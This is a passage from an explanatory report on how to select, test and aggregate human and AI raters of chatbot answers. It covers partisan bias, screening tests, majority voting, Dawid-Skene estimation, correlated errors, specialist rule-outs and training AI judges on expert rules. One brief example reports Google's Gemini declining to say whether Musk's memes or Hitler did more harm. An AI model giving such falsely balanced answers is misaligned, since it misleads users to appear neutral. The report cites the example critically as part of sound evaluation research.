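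Other contested questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's values, such as whether surgical masks block more aerosols than cloth ones. Harrison reports Hall's own warning that people may see a correct answer as slanted and a wrong one as neutral. *AI's Political Architecture* gives an example from February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini answered that it was up to each individual to decide. Training a model only to seem neutral could encourage answers like this.

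A single answer often mixes factual claims with value judgements. An answer about the death penalty might say that executions deter murder, that the state should never kill, and that researchers have settled the question of deterrence. The first statement is factual, even if the evidence for it is disputed. The second is a value judgement. The third is a claim about the state of the research, which a rater can get wrong even if nobody knows whether executions deter murder. To measure a rater's accuracy, an organiser has to ask about each statement separately, because one overall score would combine the rater's knowledge of the research with their opinion of the death penalty.

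Condorcet's jury theorem about majority votes applies only to questions with a right answer. On a question of values, a majority vote shows only which view is most common among the raters. Replacing half of them with people from another party could reverse the verdict without making it more or less accurate.

Researchers can still check whether judgements about values are consistent, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did with philosophers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had AI models debate 145 moral and opinion questions, with another AI model as the judge. They could not measure the judge's accuracy because the questions had no established answers, but they found that when the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the one who spoke second. The second debater could see the first one's argument before replying, so the debate format may explain this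 preference, rather than a flaw in the judge.

A similar check could work on human raters. Suppose one chatbot answer supports gun control and calls people who oppose it selfish, while another opposes gun control and calls people who support it selfish. A rater who objects to the insult only in the answer they disagree with is applying the rule against insults inconsistently. An organiser can detect this without deciding who is right about gun control.

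### Are better-educated raters more partisan?

None of these studies was designed to test whether better-educated people judge AI answers in a more partisan way. Rahman and colleagues recorded their judges' education but did not report how accuracy varied with it. Martel and colleagues also asked about education, but their predictions were about political motivation. Sap and colleagues compared raters by race, gender and politics.

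General research on partisanship supports only limited predictions. More educated Americans are more divided over some politicised scientific questions, so well-educated raters from opposite parties may disagree more than less educated ones about how a chatbot should answer those questions. It is unclear whether they would also judge evidence in a more partisan way, because the experiments with tables and headlines mostly tested whether partisanship grows with numeracy or analytic thinking, not with schooling.

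We also don't know how well results from tables and headlines apply to chatbots, which can produce a long argument, answer objections and adapt their case to the reader. A well-educated rater might be better at spotting a flaw in the argument, or better at using the argument to defend an opinion they already held.

A direct test would give raters AI answers to factual political questions, with planted errors that favour each side equally often. Researchers would then measure each rater's partisan gap and compare the average gap among graduates and non-graduates. With N raters, half of them graduates, the standard error of that comparison is

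2s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the measured gap across raters. Suppose that each rater judges 20 items where the correct verdict suits their politics and 20 where it doesn't, and is right about 70% of the time. Chance alone would then give the gap a standard deviation of about 14.5 points. If raters' true gaps also vary by 10 points, s is about 17.6. Detecting a five-point difference between graduates and non-graduates four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 390 raters. With 68 raters, as in Rahman and colleagues' study, the margin of error would be more than eight points either way.

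## How should evaluators be chosen, tested and combined?

The quickest way to choose raters is by their credentials. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on the quality of charts, admitted only crowd workers with at least a bachelor's degree, a suitable occupation and an approval rate of 97% or more on earlier jobs. But a high approval rate shows only that past clients accepted the work, which may still have been wrong, and crowd workers usually report their own qualifications.

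### Claimed and tested ability

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared people who claimed relevant expertise with people who didn't. The 73 participants each read 48 Reddit comments containing "they" or a related form and decided whether the pronoun meant a group, an unspecified person (as in "a driver who loses their licence") or a particular person.

| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
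| Crowd workers who claimed skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowd workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

Claiming expertise made almost no difference. Hartmann suspects that many people who ticked "English language" on the recruitment site didn't realise it meant linguistics. He had recruited the students for their results in linguistics classes, so only their expertise had been checked. They did better than the crowd workers, even though nearly all of them spoke English as a second language and the crowd workers were native speakers. But there were only seven students, so their lead could be due to chance (p = 0.104).

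Items with known answers test evaluators' ability directly. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, 33 crowd workers each answered ten such items, and 24 reached the pass mark of eight. Only a third of 350 applicants passed a similar screening for *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark on social norms.

Short tests measure accuracy poorly. If a rater gets 16 of 20 items right, the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of

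√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09

If a rater gets 16 out of 20 test items right, the 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%, so they could be barely better than a coin toss or better than most experts. With 80 right out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, 24% of raters whose true accuracy is 70% will pass, and 37% of those whose true accuracy is 80% will fail. Such a test is good at removing people who guess, but it can't reliably rank the rest. Hiding one known-answer item among every ten ordinary ones gives a much better estimate after a thousand tasks.

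A very high pass mark can exclude reliable raters. *RiskCueBench* (2026), a benchmark on spotting danger in videos, tested workers on 50 videos and required more than 98% agreement with experts on the categories. Seven people made it into the final pool. If each video had one category label, a single disagreement was enough to fail, and a rater who agreed with the experts 95% of the time would have had only an 8% chance of passing.

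Hartmann's results show other problems with selecting people by score. He dropped people who did worse than chance on the comments that required looking up the original discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. These 20 people averaged 78.5%, but he had picked them using the same answers, so some were probably just lucky and would do worse on new comments. Only two of the seven students passed both steps, although the students' average was higher than that of the 20 people he kept. The first step used only four comments per person, which may be too few to tell carelessness from bad luck. Discarding 23 of the 41 crowd workers who had claimed expertise also raised the price of 100 usable labels from about $41 to $93, compared with $69 for the students' labels.

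Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Many of Hartmann's participants treated "everyone" as referring to an unspecified person, while the instructions classed it as plural. Their comments persuaded him to revise his categories. An organiser who automatically dismissed raters for such answers would lose people who had found a real inconsistency, so any known-answer item that otherwise good raters keep getting wrong is worth rechecking.

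### Majority votes

Instead of looking for one excellent rater, an organiser can combine several ordinary ones. If five raters err independently and each is right with probability p, a majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five lay raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time, which beats one expert who is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of three such experts, also independent, would be right 90% of the time. Five lay raters may not be cheaper than one expert, though. At the average of $31 an hour that Mercor reported for AI trainers, they cost $155 an hour, which is within the range Mercor advertised for a single doctor.

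The gain shrinks quickly when raters make the same mistakes. In each of the first three cases below, a single lay rater is right 70% of the time overall.

| Five lay raters | One rater | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and 70% accurate on every item | 70% | 84% |
| All share one verdict on half the items, independent on the rest | 70% | 77% |
| Independent, 90% accurate on the easier 60% of items and 40% on the harder 40% | 70% | 72% |
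| The harder items alone | 40% | 32% |

In the second case, the five raters all give the same answer on half the items, so voting adds nothing there, and the single expert now beats them. In the third case, voting makes the easy items almost perfect but the hard ones worse, because most raters make the same mistake on them. A very large crowd would get every easy item right and every hard one wrong, scoring 60% overall, which is worse than one rater alone.

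*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining solvers, proves the general result. As a crowd grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also calculates how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how much its share of votes varies:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between their errors. The five raters who share a verdict on half the items have an error correlation of 0.5, so they are equivalent to 1.7 independent raters. Even when the correlation is only 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

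Real majority votes also fall short of what independent raters would achieve. In Hartmann's study, the students and the crowd workers who claimed expertise averaged about 70% accuracy individually, and a majority vote among them reached 86.2%. Each comment had about 13 votes on average. A majority vote of thirteen independent raters with 70% accuracy would be right more than 90% of the time, so many raters must have made the same mistake on some comments.

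AI models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that figure overstates the group's legal knowledge, because 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include a lucky guess.

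### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote also gives every rater equal weight, regardless of skill. If errors are independent and right and wrong answers are equally common, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and a lay rater who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the expert should outvote two such lay raters but not three. If all raters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a simple majority is hard to improve on. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which majority voting is optimal.

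To use such weights, an organiser has to know how accurate each rater is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this with no known answers at all. They had medical records in mind, where several people may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows who is right. For raters who flag wrong AI answers, the method works like this:

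1. Guess the truth about each answer, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate how often each rater flags wrong answers and how often they flag right ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates are that 20% of answers are wrong, that Ana flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and that Ben and Cal each flag 50% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Ana flags an answer and the other two pass it. The two possibilities have these weights:

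- The answer is wrong: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045
- The answer is right: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.026

The answer is therefore wrong with probability 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.026), or about 64%, although the majority passed it. In the next round, the answer counts as 0.64 of a catch for Ana and 0.64 of a miss for each of the others.

It may seem odd that this can work without any outside information. The method assumes that raters err independently, so the truth is the only thing that can make them agree more often than chance. A simpler calculation for three raters shows how agreement then reveals accuracy. Assume that each rater is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and better than a coin toss. Let a be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, and let c be twice a pair's rate of agreement minus 1. Under independence, c for any pair is the product of their two values of a. It follows that

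a(Ana) = √(c(Ana, Ben) × c(Ana, Cal) / c(Ben, Cal))

and the same goes for the other two. The table applies this formula to two invented teams. In the second, Ben and Cal learned from the same faulty guide and always give the same verdict.

| | Independent raters | Ben and Cal always agree |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of Ana, Ben and Cal | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 70%, 70% |
| Ana and Ben agree | 74% | 66% |
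| Ana and Cal agree | 66% | 66% |
| Ben and Cal agree | 62% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of Ana, Ben and Cal | 90%, 80%, 70% | 66%, 100%, 100% |

The formula recovers everyone's accuracy exactly for the independent team. For the other team, it rates the two people who share a misconception as perfect and the real expert as the worst. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes Dawid and Skene's approach as "a popularity contest for labels". It will underrate an expert whose fellow raters all have the same blind spot.

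Dawid and Skene's method does well in simulations where its assumptions roughly hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels per item. The method recovered 88.7% of the true labels, against 85.4% for majority voting. In another simulation, annotators' errors depended on the true category, as when a rater misses many wrong answers but rarely flags a right one. The gap then grew to 88.1% against 79.4%, because Dawid and Skene's method estimates separate error rates for each category and majority voting doesn't. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that majority voting gets much worse when up to 40% of simulated annotators are hostile, while Dawid and Skene's method keeps the lowest error of the three methods tested.

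Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that methods that assume judges are independent can keep failing however many judges an organiser adds. In one of their constructed cases, every judge is right more often than chance. When the right verdict is yes, the judges tend to vote together, usually for yes but sometimes for no. When it is no, their votes are more evenly split. A large majority for no therefore occurs only when the right verdict is yes. A method that accounts for the dependence between judges can infer this, but one that assumes independence treats the majority as overwhelming evidence for no.

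To use this, an organiser has to know how the judges' errors are related. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate this from the votes, and report better results than the classical methods on three real datasets with six AI judges. Known-answer items are a more direct check because they show whether the raters who miss an item make the same mistake. Recruiting people with different training also helps, because they are less likely to share a misconception.

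### Specialists who can only rule answers out

All these methods need raters who can judge the whole answer, but there may be nobody who can do that for a question that spans several fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only to rule out answers in their own field. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

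In one procedure, each option in a multiple-choice question belongs to one specialist's field. The organiser picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one wrong answer. The organiser then counts how often an AI model's answers avoid the options that specialists ruled out.

Let K be the number of options, A the model's accuracy, and q the share of ruled-out options that the model avoids. A correct answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer hits it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the random choice of specialist makes each wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. So 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

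A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a model avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Each rule-out carries less information than a full answer, so the organiser needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rule-outs as ordinary labels to reach the same precision. That is about four times as many for the model above, and 71 times as many for a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

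Yin and colleagues tested the formula on small OpenAI models. The table compares their accuracy estimates with the score on the whole benchmark. The number after each ± sign is the estimate's typical standard deviation. The last column combines the estimate from ordinary labels with the estimate from K − 1 times as many rule-outs, giving more weight to the more precise one.

| Benchmark | Whole benchmark | Sample of ordinary labels | Same number of rule-outs | Combined |
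|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |

Rule-outs alone came close on average, but with much larger uncertainty. The combined estimates were the most stable, although on GPQA the combination was further from the true score than either of the others. Yin and colleagues also used rule-outs to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. These systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, but the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better.

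No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the rule-outs from the answer keys, so none was wrong. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies their effect. If a model's true accuracy is 70% and 5% of the rule-outs wrongly exclude the correct answer, the estimate falls to 61% with four options and 40% with ten. The doctoral students who checked research reports in their own fields were wrong far more than 5% of the time, though saying that a disease lies outside one's specialism is probably easier. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and they point to existing corrections for some of these problems.

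### Copying experts' judgement into an AI judge

Experts are too slow and expensive to read every output, so some organisers train an AI judge to imitate them. On Hartmann's pronoun task, the best AI model scored 94.5%, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote. But the model's instructions spelled out the categories, and in many fields nobody has written down how experts decide.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, tried to do this for AI answers about news and politics. They first asked senior experts in interviews what had led to their verdicts on specific answers. They then turned the interviews into rules, with examples of answers that pass and fail. For neutrality, the rules form a flowchart that starts with the type of question. If a user asks for the case for one side, making that case counts as neutral and refusing does not. If a question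 contains a false premise, the answer should correct it.

Two other experts then applied the rules independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Finally, the researchers adjusted an AI judge to match these labels as closely as they could and tested it on new examples. They kept the labels fixed during this stage, whereas Huang and colleagues' specialists could revise theirs.

The table shows the results on the new examples. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, much like kappa, and the researchers aimed for at least 0.67. The F1 scores are averages weighted by how common each category is.

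| What they judged | Agreement between the two experts (alpha) | AI judge against the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, out of six | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different measures, so an F1 above the alpha beside it doesn't mean the AI judge was more consistent than the experts. The AI judge reproduced most individual labels, but its overall scores for how well an answer used sources had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

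Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own rules for judging sources, without expert help. In spotting bad sources, the resulting judges agreed with the experts much less (kappas of 0.03 and 0.30) than the judge built on expert rules did (0.79). But the experts' own categories defined a bad source, and the agents saw neither those categories nor any expert labels. The comparison shows that an AI system won't reproduce a particular panel's standards without being shown them, but it doesn't show that the panel's standards are better.

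All five researchers also have a commercial interest in the result, because they belong to Forum AI, which sells evaluations of this kind. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), Goldfarb founded the company with Brown, a former head of news at Meta, and its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI company. Some of its experts are paid, and others own shares in it. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* calls its team independent and bipartisan, and the people Axios names include a former Democratic Treasury secretary and a former Republican Speaker of the House. But Goldfarb and colleagues don't report the political views of the two experts who labelled neutrality. They also concede that an equally qualified panel might have produced different labels. Two people with similar views could agree just as often, and the AI judge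 would then copy any slant they shared.

### Panels for contested questions

A politically balanced panel is the most obvious protection against such a slant. Suppose raters from two parties are right 80% of the time when the correct answer suits their side and 60% when it doesn't. Suppose also that six of them vote independently and a coin toss settles ties.

| Panel | Correct answer suits party A | Correct answer suits party B |
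|---|---|---|
| Six raters from party A | 94% | 68% |
| Three raters from each party | 84% | 84% |

Voting makes the one-party panel more accurate but also more partisan. The gap grows from 20 points for a single rater to 26 for the panel. The balanced panel has no gap and is slightly more accurate on average, but this depends on the two parties having equal and opposite biases. If one side is more biased, a panel with equal numbers from each will still have some slant. Balance also can't correct a mistake both sides share.

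There is less evidence from real panels. Allen and colleagues' politically balanced crowds nearly matched fact-checkers, but that result alone doesn't show how much the balance contributed. Forum AI's panel doesn't show this either, because there is no unbalanced panel to compare it with.

When a question depends on values, a single verdict from a balanced panel can hide disagreement between groups. On Birdwatch, a panel split evenly between the parties would have rated about 55% of Democrats' notes helpful, but most Democrats' ratings were favourable and most Republicans' were not. Reporting each group's ratings separately shows this disagreement. It also shows when the stricter group changes with the kind of post, as Sap and colleagues found.

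Reporting each group's judgments separately requires more raters. If 100 people judge an answer and half approve, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Splitting them into two groups of 50 raises it to about 14 points for each group. Preference training also needs a single score for each answer, so someone still has to decide how much each group counts. Goldfarb and colleagues currently reduce every disagreement to one label, using a majority vote of a larger group if necessary, but they plan to start recording where experts differ.

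An organiser can also hide cues that suggest a political side, such as the name of the politician who made a claim or the company that built a chatbot. None of the rater studies described so far randomly hid such cues to test whether partisan gaps shrank. The nearest evidence is that Kahan and colleagues found no partisan gap when their table was about skin cream rather than gun control. However, that experiment changed the whole topic, which an organiser can't do when raters have to judge answers about gun control.

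Hiding cues can also remove useful information. In Allen and colleagues' study, it took fewer lay raters to match the fact-checkers when the raters could see who had published an article. A publisher's name may trigger partisan feeling, but it is also evidence of the article's reliability. To find out which effect is larger, an organiser could show the name to a random half of the raters, then compare the two halves' accuracy on known-answer items and their partisan gaps.
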